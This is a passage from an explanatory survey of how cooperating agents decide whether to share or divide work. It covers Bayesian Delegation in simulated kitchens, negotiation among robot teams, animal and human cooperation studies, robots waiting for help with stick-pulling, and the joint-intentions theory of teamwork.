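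Estimating the benefit without knowing the partner's plan is the difficult part. Kamar and colleagues represent Alice's beliefs about Bob's plan as a probabilistic recipe tree with two kinds of branching node. At an AND node, every branch must be done. Dinner, for instance, needs both an appetiser and a main course. At an OR node, Bob will choose one branch, and each has a probability of being chosen. In their example, he makes mushroom puffs with probability 0.7 and otherwise makes one of two salads.

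The agent works up from the bottom of the tree:

- At an AND node, it multiplies the branches' chances of success and adds up their costs.
- At an OR node, it averages the branches' chances of success, and their costs, weighting each branch by its probability.
- The value of the whole tree is its expected benefit minus its expected cost.

To decide whether to help, the agent compares the current tree with the tree as it would be after the help. Suppose Bob's mushroom puffs have a 50% chance of success because he is short of pastry, and would have a 90% chance if Alice bought some. His salads have a 90% chance either way. Her help would raise the appetiser's chance of success from 62% to 90%, a gain of 2.8 points if the appetiser is worth 10.

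The method also allows a complete dinner to be worth more than its separate dishes, which makes the gain larger. If the main course succeeds 80% of the time and a complete dinner is worth an extra 20 points, the pastry adds another 4.5 points. An agent that considered only Bob's dish would underestimate the value of its help.

The tree also saves a lot of computation. Suppose each action has two possible recipes, each recipe has three parts, and there are two levels of detail. The number of complete recipes is on the order of 2⁹, or 512, while the size of the tree is on the order of 6², or 36. The gap widens quickly with each further level. The saving matters because an agent has to repeat the comparison for every kind of help it considers.

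Kamar and colleagues tested the method in Colored Trails, a simulated environment for experiments on group decisions. They varied the cost of helping and how uncertain the agents were about the world and about each other's abilities. Agents that weighed benefits against costs did better than agents with fixed rules in every configuration. The fixed rules were a fairly weak comparison, since they ignored costs that the experiment varied. The agents also knew or could estimate the value, cost and chance of success of each action, and could trust each other to be truthful.

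The threshold for joining is a simple case of the same principle. Joining gains *c* − *s* with probability *p* and loses *s* − *w* with probability 1 − *p*, and comparing the two gives the first formula again. But unlike Wang and colleagues' cooks, who cannot talk to each other, Alice can ask Bob what he is making. The method treats asking as another helpful action with its own penalty.

### Buying coordination

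Robots that can communicate can agree on a joint plan before they commit to it. *Hoplites* (Kalra, Stentz and Ferguson, 2004) is a system for teams of robots that trade with each other. A robot earns notional money for useful work and pays for the resources it uses, so a good plan makes a profit. The system is designed to let robots change how they coordinate as the demands of the task change.

*Hoplites* (Kalra, Ferguson and Stentz, 2005) describes two ways for robots to coordinate. In passive coordination, each robot quickly makes its own plan based on what its teammates are doing. In active coordination, robots negotiate a more complex plan that commits several of them at once. A robot starts with passive coordination. If the best plan it can find alone is poor, it can look for a joint plan and offer its teammates a share of the proceeds for taking part. They accept if the offer is better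 than what they would earn otherwise.

Negotiation replaces the guess about *p* in the threshold with an agreement, and a teammate who has accepted payment will very probably turn up. The price also reflects the teammate's alternatives, because a robot with something valuable to do elsewhere will ask for more. The joint plan goes ahead only if it is worth more than the work that everyone gives up for it. An agent that only watches its partner has to estimate from the partner's movements both whether it will turn up and what else it could be doing.

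In experiments, Kalra and colleagues' robots clearly outperformed the nearest competing systems. Their lead was largest on the most complex problems, where one would expect the option of a joint plan to help. One set of tests was a security sweep, in which the robots have to search an area together. Kalra, Ferguson and Stentz (2007), in *A Generalized Framework for Solving Tightly-coupled Multirobot Planning Problems*, later tried the approach on large autonomous vehicles exploring outdoors under constraints that tied their movements together. The computation it needed was competitive with that of much simpler methods. Starting with plans that are quick to compute and negotiating only when these are poor seems to be a good way to limit computation.

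The approach needs a reliable communication channel and robots that keep their agreements. It would also be slow for decisions that last only a few steps, since negotiating over a short task, such as chopping a tomato, could take as long as doing it.

### Learning where coordination pays

In 2009, Francisco Melo and Manuela Veloso proposed a method in which each robot learns by trial and error where it needs to coordinate with others. Robots moving around a building can ignore each other most of the time and need to coordinate only in a few places, such as a narrow doorway. The method requires neither a price nor a prior estimate of the benefit.

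The robot gets one extra action, "coordinate", which carries a small penalty. When the robot chooses it, it tries to find out where the other robot is and then picks a move that takes both positions into account. Otherwise it considers only its own position. The robot learns the value of "coordinate" in each place just as it learns the value of turning left, and the penalty discourages it from using the action where it makes no difference.

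For example, suppose that a robot loses 1 point each time it checks on the other robot, and 20 points if the two clash in the doorway. If they would otherwise clash a fifth of the time, checking there saves 4 points on average and deducts only 1. In the middle of an empty room, checking still deducts a point but prevents no clashes, so the robot will learn to stop checking there.

This also keeps learning manageable. If two robots can each be in 50 places, there are 2,500 combinations of positions, and a robot that always considered the other's position would have to learn a value for every one. It has far fewer values to learn if it considers the other robot only near the doorway.

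With this method, a robot has to go through the doorway many times before it learns that the doorway matters, while Bayesian Delegation can make a reasonable choice in a kitchen that the agent has never seen. The robot also learns when to take its teammate into account, which is slightly different from learning when to plan jointly. Taking the teammate into account might mean letting it through first, and two robots that take turns at a door are still carrying out separate plans.

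### What chimpanzees and people choose

Animals face a version of the same choice. In 2006 Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello published an experiment in which chimpanzees could decide whether to bring in a partner. Food lay out of reach on a tray that had a rope threaded through it. To bring the tray in, a chimpanzee had to pull both ends of the rope at once, because pulling only one end drew the rope out of the tray. A potential partner waited in the next room, behind a door the chimpanzee could open.

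The researchers varied the distance between the ends of the rope. When the ends were close together, one chimpanzee could hold both and get the food alone. When they were too far apart, the task required cooperation. The chimpanzees opened the door for a partner mainly when they needed one, so they distinguished between the two cases.

In a second study, they could choose between two partners, one better at the task than the other. After working with both, they tended to recruit the better one the next day. In terms of the threshold, they responded to *p*, the chance that the joint effort would succeed, as well as to the value of working alone. The experiment does not show how they would weigh one against the other, because it included no cases where a partner was helpful but unnecessary.

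People seem to share work even when they would do better alone. In 2022, Arianna Curioni and colleagues reported five experiments in which adults could reach a goal either individually or with a partner. The researchers made acting together more demanding than acting alone, but participants consistently preferred it across the experiments. Curioni and colleagues suggest that people find acting together rewarding in itself.

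One can express the pleasure of working together as a bonus added to *c*, the value of joint work. If joint work is worth 5 points and solo work 6, no probability of success justifies joining. With a bonus of 2, joint work is worth 7, and a person who gets 2 points if left waiting should join if the probability is above 0.8. The bonus would have to be larger to explain someone joining a less reliable partner.

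People may prefer to work together even when dividing the work would be faster, and an agent that works with them should allow for this. Bayesian Delegation's prior gives higher probability to faster plans, so the agent would at first underestimate the chance that a person intends to share a sub-task that would be quicker to divide. Observing the person's movements might correct this within a few steps, if people move differently enough when they share a sub-task than when they divide it. It is also unclear whether the agent should discourage this by going off to do separate work, since people who value the company may not want the fastest plan.

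### Trained agents in a kitchen where cooperation is optional

Agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to do something closer to the opposite. *Who is Helping Whom?* tested four such agents, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, in a kitchen with a long counter in the middle. Either cook can walk round the counter and make soup alone. Passing onions across it is quicker, but it fails if the other cook does not pick them up. The choice is therefore a stag hunt, in which passing onions corresponds to hunting the stag.

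The researchers paired trained agents with a learned computer model of a human player from earlier work and averaged the results over ten runs. Each pair had to deliver three soups. To measure cooperation, they looked for what they call interdependent actions, where one cook's action sets up an action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up.

| Trained agent | Time for three soups | Share of actions that were interdependent | Agent's set-ups that the human model used | Human model's set-ups that the agent used |
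|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 814 | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| COLE | 850 | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| MEP | 897 | 12% | 21% | 28% |
| FCP | 910 | 12% | 34% | 15% |

Most set-ups went unused, whichever partner made them. Even in the best case, a partner used only about two in five of the other's set-ups.

The researchers conclude that speed and teamwork need not go together, noting that HSP's team was faster than COLE's but less interdependent. This is true of those two teams, but across all four pairs, the two faster teams were also the two more interdependent. By contrast, when each agent worked with a copy of itself, the most interdependent team, the pair of HSP agents, was the slowest, at 866, while the pair of FCP agents took 809 with only 13% of their actions interdependent. With so few teams, neither pattern is strong evidence.

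They also measured which cook helped the other more, by dividing the number of times each cook set something up for the other by the number of times it benefited. The human model scored 2.58 with HSP and 8.67 with MEP, which suggests that it did most of the helping. These ratios are hard to trust. Each time one cook helps, the other benefits, so in any single run one cook's ratio should be the inverse of the other's. But the averages for COLE and the human model are 1.19 and 1.01, which would mean that both gave more help than they received. Averaging ratios over several runs can produce this, because a few lopsided runs dominate the result.

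The true rate of successful set-ups is probably higher than the table suggests, because the measure counts any action that a partner could have used. If a cook puts an onion down to free its hands and picks it up again later, the measure counts this as an offer that the partner ignored. The human model often picked up things that it had put down itself.

Even so, the figures give a rough idea of *p* for a cook at that counter. The trained agents used between 15% and 30% of what the human model put down for them. Suppose, as in the invented example, that a successful joint plan is worth 10, working alone 6 and being left waiting 2. A cook should then pass onions only if the partner picks up more than half of them, or more than a third if leaving the partner waiting is also worth only 2 to the team. None of the four agents reaches even the lower figure. A person working with one of them might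 pass an onion or two, see them sit there, and sensibly start carrying the onions round the counter.

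## Turning the choice into actions, and how well the method works

An allocation assigns sub-tasks but doesn't specify the moves needed to complete them. A cook that has settled on "*i* chops the tomato, *j* chops the lettuce" still has to decide where to step next. In Bayesian Delegation, the cook plans this move in one of two ways, depending on whether it shares its sub-task with another cook.

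### Planning around teammates

When cook *i* has a sub-task to itself, it plans in three steps:

1. For each teammate, it works out how that teammate would carry out its own sub-task if everybody else stood still.
2. It adds these predicted movements to its model of the kitchen, so that the teammates become moving obstacles.
3. It finds the cheapest way to finish its own sub-task in that kitchen. This plan is its best response to the predictions.

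In step 2, the agent replaces the transition function *T* with

*T*′(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) · ∏ⱼ π⁰ⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *s*)

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, the sum runs over all of these, and π⁰ⱼ is the predicted policy of teammate *j*. The new function depends only on *i*'s own action, so *i* can plan as if it were alone. (The formula that Wang and colleagues printed has *a*ᵢ and *a*₋ᵢ the wrong way round.)

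Suppose both cooks want to go through the gap in Partial-Divider, and *i* predicts that *j* will enter it on the next step. If *i* tries to enter too, neither moves, because two cooks cannot enter the same square. The penalty for *i* is 1.1 for trying to enter and 1 for standing still. Standing still also lets *j* through, so *i* waits.

The predictions are shallow because *i* assumes that *j* ignores where *i* is going, when *j* is planning around *i* in the same way. Two cooks who meet at the gap could both wait, or both step aside in the same direction. They plan again after every step, but they may repeat the mistake if their reasoning is identical.

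### Planning as one team

When cooks share a sub-task, each of them imagines a central planner that controls everyone working on it. The planner looks for the most efficient sequence of joint moves that finishes the sub-task, where each joint move includes one move per cook. Each cook then carries out only its own part.

This is enough to produce hand-offs without messages. Suppose five squares in a row contain, from west to east, a tomato, cook *i*, a closed counter, cook *j* and a knife station. The best joint plan takes four steps:

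| Step | *i* moves | *j* moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | Stay | *i* picks up the tomato |
| 2 | East | Stay | *i* puts it on the counter |
| 3 | Stay | West | *j* picks it up |
| 4 | Stay | East | *j* chops it |

The program has no action for passing, but the search finds the hand-off because it is the most efficient way to bring the tomato to the knife. Cook *i* runs the whole search and follows the first column of moves, while *j* runs its own search and follows the second.

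The two searches may give different results. A longer counter has several equally good places for the tomato, and the planner explores possible runs partly at random, so *i* may head for the northern end while *j* waits at the southern end. This usually does little harm, because once the tomato is on the counter, both cooks can see it and plan from there.

The problem is worse when one cook holds a plate and the other holds the lettuce that belongs on it. One of them has to put its item down so that the other can combine the two. If each plans for the other to do this, neither does, and if each plans to do it itself, both put their items down and may then both pick them up again.

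Joint plans also take much more computation. With five actions each, two cooks have 25 combinations at every step and three have 125. Over four steps, one cook has 625 possible sequences, two have about 390,000, and three have about 244 million. The planner is limited to 100 simulated runs, so it uses its cost estimates to choose which sequences to explore. If a third cook is working on something else, the imagined planner controls only the two who share the sub-task and treats the third as a moving obstacle.

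### The simulations of 2020

Wang and colleagues tested the method on all nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, running each with 20 random seeds (numbers that determine a program's chance events). They compared Bayesian Delegation with the four agents from their experiment on people's judgments: Fixed Beliefs, which does not update its beliefs; Uniform Priors, which lacks the informed prior; Divide and Conquer, which excludes shared sub-tasks; and Greedy, which has no model of its teammates and takes whichever sub-task it can finish fastest.

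In the first set of runs, every cook in a team used the same algorithm. The figures are averages over the nine pairs.

| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks completed, two / three cooks | Shuffles, two / three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% / 96% | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% / 92% | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% / 91% | 5.3 / 5.0 |
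| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% / 67% | 13.1 / 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% / 62% | 17.2 / 12.0 |

A shuffle is an action that undoes the one before it, such as stepping right after stepping left, or putting a plate straight back after picking it up. In one example, two cooks who want to pass each other keep stepping from side to side at the same moment, without colliding or getting past each other. With two cooks, Bayesian Delegation had about one shuffle per run, while Greedy had 17.

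A cook with no valid sub-task moves at random. Wang and colleagues found that these random moves improved the comparison agents, which otherwise often got stuck and blocked each other. They made no difference to Bayesian Delegation, which always gives every cook a sub-task.

### Which parts of the method matter

Removing shared sub-tasks hurt performance most, roughly doubling the time with two cooks. The size of this effect depends partly on the choice of kitchens. Nearly two thirds of the difference between the two methods comes from Full-Divider, where cooks have to pass things over the counter and pairs of Divide and Conquer agents almost always reached the 100-step limit.

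The rest of the difference comes from kitchens where one cook could do everything. Averaged over Open-Divider and Partial-Divider, Divide and Conquer took about 57 steps and Bayesian Delegation about 38. With the Tomato recipe in Partial-Divider, they took 34 and 20, probably because passing the tomato over the counter is quicker than walking through the gap. In Open-Divider, all five kinds of agent took roughly the same time on that recipe. Sharing therefore helped even where it was optional, but only if the layout made it worthwhile.

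Greedy lacks both shared sub-tasks and a model of others, so the fairest comparison for it is Divide and Conquer, which lacks only the shared sub-tasks. With two cooks, the two methods were equally slow, so knowing what a teammate was doing apparently saved no time when the cooks could not use that knowledge to help each other. With three cooks, Divide and Conquer was almost nine steps faster.

A pair of cooks takes about 15 more steps with equal priors than with the informed prior. When no allocation stands out at the start, two cooks can easily pick different ones. The informed prior works partly as a convention, because both cooks calculate it from the same kitchen and usually end up favouring the same allocation.

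This also explains why updating helped so little. Without it, a pair of cooks took 2.3 more steps, about the size of the statistical uncertainty in that difference. Fixed Beliefs was slightly faster in three of the nine pairs of kitchen and recipe. With three cooks, removing updating added 6.8 steps, which is harder to attribute to chance.

According to Wang and colleagues, learning about teammates matters most for recipes that cooks can complete in several orders. Their main example is Salad in Full-Divider. If cooks that never update their beliefs start with different orders, they can coordinate only by luck. Fixed Beliefs and Greedy also frequently got stuck with each cook holding one of two items that needed to be combined. Cooks using Bayesian Delegation can get unstuck because a cook that sees its teammate making progress on a sub-task revises its beliefs and gives way.

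With a third cook, the method's lead grew over three of the alternatives but shrank from 36 steps to 33 over Divide and Conquer, although Wang and colleagues describe the lead as larger with three cooks. Bayesian Delegation itself finished less than one step sooner with three cooks than with two. So the method kept the extra cook from slowing the team down, but that cook did little useful work in kitchens this small.

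### Results with unfamiliar partners

Wang and colleagues then paired each agent with each of the other four types, again over all nine combinations. No agent had any prior experience with its partner.

| Agent | Steps with its own type | Steps with Bayesian Delegation | Average steps with the other four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 36.6 | 48.8 |
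| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 38.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 58.9 | 63.4 |

Three of the four alternatives did much better when paired with Bayesian Delegation than with a copy of themselves. The result for the fourth, Fixed Beliefs, hardly changed.

The results for Uniform Priors suggest that a pair needs only one cook with an informed prior. Two cooks without informed priors took 50 steps, but a Uniform Priors cook took 36.6 when paired with Bayesian Delegation and 38.0 when paired with Fixed Beliefs. The informed cook has a reason to start on a particular sub-task, and the other can infer that sub-task from its movements and adapt. Updating beliefs therefore seems to help more when partners start with different expectations than when both favour the same allocation.

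With unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation beat Uniform Priors by only 0.6 steps on average, less than the uncertainty in either average. This comparison slightly understates its lead, because Bayesian Delegation is the best partner and its own average excludes pairings with itself. But with the partners both methods shared (Fixed Beliefs, Divide and Conquer, and Greedy), the lead was still under one step.

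These partners were also fairly familiar. All five agents received the same list of sub-tasks and used the same planner, and four of them were versions of one algorithm. The experiment shows that the method can cope with a partner that lacks some of the method's parts. It did not test human partners, or partners that divide up the recipe differently or pursue something outside the list.

### Small kitchens and heavy computation

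All the results come from small grids that every cook can see in full, with recipes of at most six sub-tasks, which the program supplies in advance. Even on these problems, each run with two cooks took three hours and used up to 15 gigabytes of memory. That is about five minutes per step for a run of 35 steps. The 900 two-cook runs in which both cooks used the same algorithm must have taken about 2,700 hours of processor time.

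*Resonating Minds* (2021) independently reran the published code on all nine combinations and timed it. The paper says that estimating expected rewards, which Bayesian Delegation does for every action it observes, can be very demanding. The paper's own agent instead works out what it would do in its partner's position with a given intention, and assigns that action a probability of 0.9. It then finds its path with an ordinary search that ignores where the partner will go next. This search takes much less computation than planning a best response, but one agent can block another's way.

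The researchers also found that agents in these kitchens can get stuck putting items down for each other and picking them up again. They reduced the problem by penalising an agent for touching an item it had just put down. The problem did not arise in their soup-making kitchens, where dispensers supplied unlimited ingredients. So the deadlocks that Bayesian Delegation overcomes arise partly because the kitchens contain exactly one of each item.

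### Is the cooking game a good test of coordination?

Researchers more often use the soup-making version of Overcooked. It has become a standard test of zero-shot coordination, where agents trained separately have to work together without practice. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argued in *OvercookedV2* that it is a poor test of this ability.

Ten agents per kitchen each trained with a copy of itself, and were then paired with one another. In three of the five kitchens, scores fell sharply with the new partners. The agents may have learned incompatible conventions. They might also have been unable to handle situations that never arose with their own copies, such as plates lying on several counters.

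To tell these explanations apart, Gessler and colleagues let the agents play in all pairings and saved every tenth state. They then again trained each agent with a copy of itself, starting every game from one of the saved states, and repeated the process ten times. The agents encountered more situations but still never trained with each other.

| Kitchen | Score with new partners, before | Score with new partners, after | Gap to score with own copy, before | Gap, after |
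|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the gap came from unfamiliar states. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where two cooks in separate areas have to pass items to each other, but less so for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained even though scores with new partners doubled. The saved states also came from games with the same partners the agents later faced in the test, so the agents may have learned something about those partners' habits.

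The criticism does not apply directly to Bayesian Delegation, which is not trained and plans from whatever state it is in. But Gessler and colleagues also argue that when everybody sees everything, agents that each calculate the best joint plans fail only if they pick plans that clash immediately. This point does apply, because Wang and colleagues' imagined central planner works this way. The cooks can recover when their plans differ because everything is visible, so the results are weak evidence about kitchens where one cook knows something that the other can't see.

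### Kitchens where one cook has hidden information

Gessler and colleagues built such kitchens for OvercookedV2, with its hidden recipes. The cooks see only part of the room, and delivering the wrong dish can cost points. There are three kinds of layout:

- In **Grounded Coordination**, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, at a cost.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was right and can use this to agree on a signal.
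- In **Demo Cook**, the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot.

Agents trained with copies of themselves did well with those copies but badly with other partners, because they had learned private signals such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. Neither training from saved states nor two established methods for coordinating with new partners solved the problem. Gessler and colleagues concluded that fundamentally new methods were needed.

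General progress in language models overturned that conclusion within two years. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), including one of the OvercookedV2 researchers, asked language models with standard programming tools to write the cooks' behaviour as code. Each model had up to two hours and was told to write a program that would do well with independently written partners, but it could test the program only with a copy of the same program. The finished program ran without the language model.

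| Layout | Plain training, with own copy | Plain training, with others | Best earlier method, with others | Claude Fable 5.1's programs, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
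| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 |

"Others" in the last column means programs from separate runs of the same model, but programs written by different models also worked well together. Some programs take on complementary roles, predict how the partner will respond, and switch to a new convention if the partner departs from the old one. Wang and colleagues built similar abilities into Bayesian Delegation by hand.

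The test layouts may have been in the models' training data. Both Claude models could name all six layouts, although none of the four main models could reconstruct one exactly. GPT-6 Astra could not name any, yet its programs also beat every earlier method, and the models did well on two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed. Training on similar text may also explain why separately written programs work together. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean. The kitchen experiments included no human players, so they do not show whether the models and people share that understanding.

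### Adding new orders and conversation

Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, returned to Wang and colleagues' kitchens and removed two of their simplifications. New orders arrive while the cooks are working, and in some runs the cooks cannot see all of the objects or each other's actions. Their agent keeps probabilities over allocations as in Bayesian Delegation, but it also sends messages and treats its partner's messages as evidence:

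*P*(*ta* | *H*) ∝ *P*(*ta*) · ∏ₜ *P*(**a**ₜ | *s*ₜ, *ta*) · *P*(**z**ₜ | *ta*)

Here **z**ₜ stands for the messages at time *t*, and a language model supplies their probabilities. The agent sends a message only when it is uncertain enough, as measured by entropy, which is largest when all the allocations are equally probable. Suppose the threshold is half the maximum entropy. If four allocations have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 68% of the maximum, so the agent sends a message. It doesn't send one if the probabilities are 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, because the entropy is then only about 21% of the maximum.

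When the cooks could see everything, talking made little difference, and a version of Bayesian Delegation adapted to handle orders as they arrived did about as well. When the cooks could not see everything, the talking agents finished 18 steps sooner on average, and the same agents without messages took about 59% longer. The advantage generally grew with the number of orders. These results fit Gessler and colleagues' argument that full visibility removes much of the need to communicate. The evidence is limited to two layouts and six runs per condition, and agents could send messages without penalty and every message arrived.

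Hidden recipes also make it harder to infer what a partner is doing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the original soup kitchens have only one recipe, so an agent only has to predict where its partner will go. Its test uses a ring-shaped corridor where the cooks lose sight of each other when they are on opposite sides. It has three recipes, all using onions and tomatoes, so an agent has to infer the recipe from what is in the pot and which ingredients its partner fetches.

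Some newer tests leave out the choice between working jointly and dividing the work. In *DuoCook* (2026), five models that plan from images completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders across 20 kitchens, some of which require cooks to pass items. But one model controls both cooks, acting as the central planner that Wang and colleagues' agents only imagine, so the cooks cannot disagree about the plan. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses Bayesian Delegation as a comparison method in a cooking simulation, but does not let two agents work on the same sub-task, which removes the part of the method that mattered most in 2020.

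## Waiting, switching and leaving a shared sub-task

A cook running Bayesian Delegation chooses its sub-task again after every time step, so it can abandon a hand-off halfway through without penalty and without having to warn its partner.

The cooks switch less readily than this suggests, because the evidence accumulates. Suppose cook *i* has put a tomato on the counter, and *j* walks three steps towards it before turning round to fetch the lettuce. On open floor, each step towards the tomato multiplies the odds that *j* is coming for it by about 17, and each step back divides those odds by the same amount. If *i* started out undecided, three steps back only make it undecided again, and it changes its mind on the fourth. This delay arises because the formula assumes that *j* has been doing the same thing all along.

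The exception is that agents reset to fresh priors when the team finishes a sub-task or can start a new one. Wang and colleagues plotted a run of the Salad recipe in the Partial-Divider kitchen, in which the first reset came after seven steps.

The reset applies to every cook. It makes sense for one that has just finished a sub-task, since its last few moves reveal little about what it will do next. But if *i* finishes chopping the tomato while *j* is on its way to the lettuce, *i* also returns to a fresh prior about *j* and discards the evidence of which way *j* was walking, although nothing about *j*'s work has changed.

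### Knowing when one's own part is done

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a cook sharing a sub-task cannot tell when it has finished its own part. In their example, one cook has to pass a lettuce and a tomato over the counter for the other to chop. The first cook could move on once the lettuce is on the counter, but it stays assigned to the sub-task until the lettuce is chopped. In the four-step hand-off of a tomato described earlier, *i* stands still for the last two steps. If the knife were ten squares further away, *i* would wait ten more steps.

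The program does not represent each cook's part in a shared sub-task, and in a joint plan it treats "stay" as a move like any other. One possible test of whether *i* is still needed would use costs that the planner can already calculate. If the cost of *j* finishing the sub-task alone is no higher than the cost of the two cooks finishing it together, *i* is no longer needed. While the lettuce is on *i*'s side of a closed counter, *j* could not finish alone, so *i* should stay. Once the lettuce is on the counter, the two costs are equal and *i* can go.

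Even then, *i* might have no other sub-task to switch to, because an allocation gives each cook exactly one sub-task. *i* cannot chop the tomato alone, and *j* is still busy with the lettuce, so no allocation describes *i* fetching a tomato for *j* to chop later. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents able to recognise when their own part is done could look ahead to sub-tasks that cannot start yet. Such agents would have to plan across several sub-tasks at once, and the planner already takes minutes per step.

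### How long to wait for help

Deciding whether to keep waiting is harder for an agent that has to hold something until help arrives than for a cook who can put down a tomato and walk away, because the agent can do nothing else while it waits. Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues studied this choice in *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics* (2001), using small wheeled robots that pulled sticks out of the ground.

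Their arena was a circle 80 cm across with four sticks, each too long for one robot to pull out. The robots exchanged no messages and wandered about until they bumped into something. A robot that found a free stick lifted it halfway and held on, and if a second robot gripped the same stick from the other side, it could pull the stick out completely. A robot could tell whether a stick was free from how quickly its arm rose. The researchers varied the gripping time, which is how long a robot holds a stick before giving up and searching again. They used two to six real robots, a detailed simulator and a simple probabilistic model, and the results from the three agreed well.

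The best gripping time depended on the number of robots per stick:

- **With more robots than sticks**, longer waits raised the number of sticks pulled per minute up to a plateau. Even if robots are holding all four sticks, a fifth robot is free to help, so a robot loses nothing by waiting.
- **With fewer robots than sticks**, there was a best waiting time, and longer waits made things worse. If the robots wait for ever, each ends up holding a different stick and nobody is left to help.

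The same deadlock is possible with exactly as many robots as sticks.

Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues, in *A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*, derived these two patterns mathematically. If the number of searching robots *N* stays constant, the probability that nobody comes during a wait of length *w* is

exp(−*aNw*)

where *a* is the rate at which one searching robot comes across the waiting one. Suppose a single searcher would take 200 seconds on average, so that *a* = 0.005 per second. A robot that waits 100 seconds then waits in vain 61% of the time with one searcher, but only 14% of the time with four. A longer wait raises *w*, which helps, but if every robot waits longer, fewer are searching and *N* falls. When robots are scarce, the second effect eventually wins.

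Their model also covers tasks that need more than two robots. Each time another robot joins a waiting group, every robot in the group restarts its waiting timer. If no other robot arrives before the timers run out, the whole group gives up, so a task that needs five robots can waste the time of four.

### Why unequal patience helped

Two robots with the same gripping time pulled out the most sticks when both waited about 30 seconds. But in simulation, a pair in which one robot waited 5 seconds and the other 500 pulled out about 50% more. The robot that waited longer in effect specialised in holding sticks, and the other in helping.

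The numbers in Ijspeert and colleagues' model may explain why the difference was so large. While one robot holds a stick, three other sticks are free, and the second robot can recognise the held stick from only about 35% of directions. The chance that its next grip is on the held stick is therefore 0.35/3.35, or about 10%. Because it will typically grip the wrong stick many times first, it should let go quickly, while its partner has to keep holding. If both robots use the same waiting time, either the helper wastes time on the wrong sticks or the holder gives up too soon.

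The advantage disappeared once there were more robots than sticks. A trial with two real robots showed a similar gain of 45%, but it was run only once. Trials with three and four robots showed no significant gain.

Ijspeert and colleagues also let a waiting robot call for help with a directional signal that searching robots could follow. In simulation, this nearly doubled the rate in small groups. For groups of more than nine robots, the probabilistic model predicted that signalling would be harmful, because several robots answer the same call and get in each other's way. That prediction is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to adjust two of the model's probabilities to fit the simulations with signalling.

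The cooks in Wang and colleagues' kitchens can see each other, so a cook expecting a hand-off can leave as soon as its partner is clearly walking away. Watching helps much less when the partner is standing still. Adding a time limit would be sensible for such cases, although two cooks waiting for each other with the same limit would both give up at the same moment.

### Leaving only after telling the others

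A robot without signals can let go of a stick without letting another robot down, because none was relying on it, whereas agents in a joint plan do rely on each other. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) illustrates the difference with cars. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but they are not a team. If the driver in front learns that the road ahead is closed, they can simply turn off. Drivers who decide to travel in a convoy are a team, so the driver in front should let the others know before turning off.

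Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions makes this obligation part of what it means to share a goal. A team has a joint commitment to a goal *p* if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want it to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will keep *p* as a "weak goal" until they mutually know that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

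A member with a weak goal is either still pursuing *p*, or has privately found out that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this mutually believed. So it can stop working on a goal that has become pointless, but it must try to let the rest of the team know. It cannot drop the goal just because something better has come up.

In the fully visible kitchens, the cooks meet part of this obligation without communicating, since both can see that the tomato is chopped. But *j* cannot see that *i* has decided to abandon a hand-off, and Bayesian Delegation lets *i* abandon it whenever another allocation becomes slightly more probable.

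Mutual belief is demanding because it requires that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. If messages can get lost, a cook who calls out that the tomato is ready needs to hear that *j* got the message, *j* needs to know that this answer arrived, and no number of confirmations is enough. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue with an example that joint behaviour does not require this standard condition. They show that a different form of common belief, which agents can have without the standard kind, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour.

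### STEAM and the price of a message

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) implemented the theory in a program called STEAM. Tambe had been building teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training, with separate coordination rules for each situation, and the teams kept failing in unforeseen ways. In one exercise, the company stopped at a holding point while a scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.

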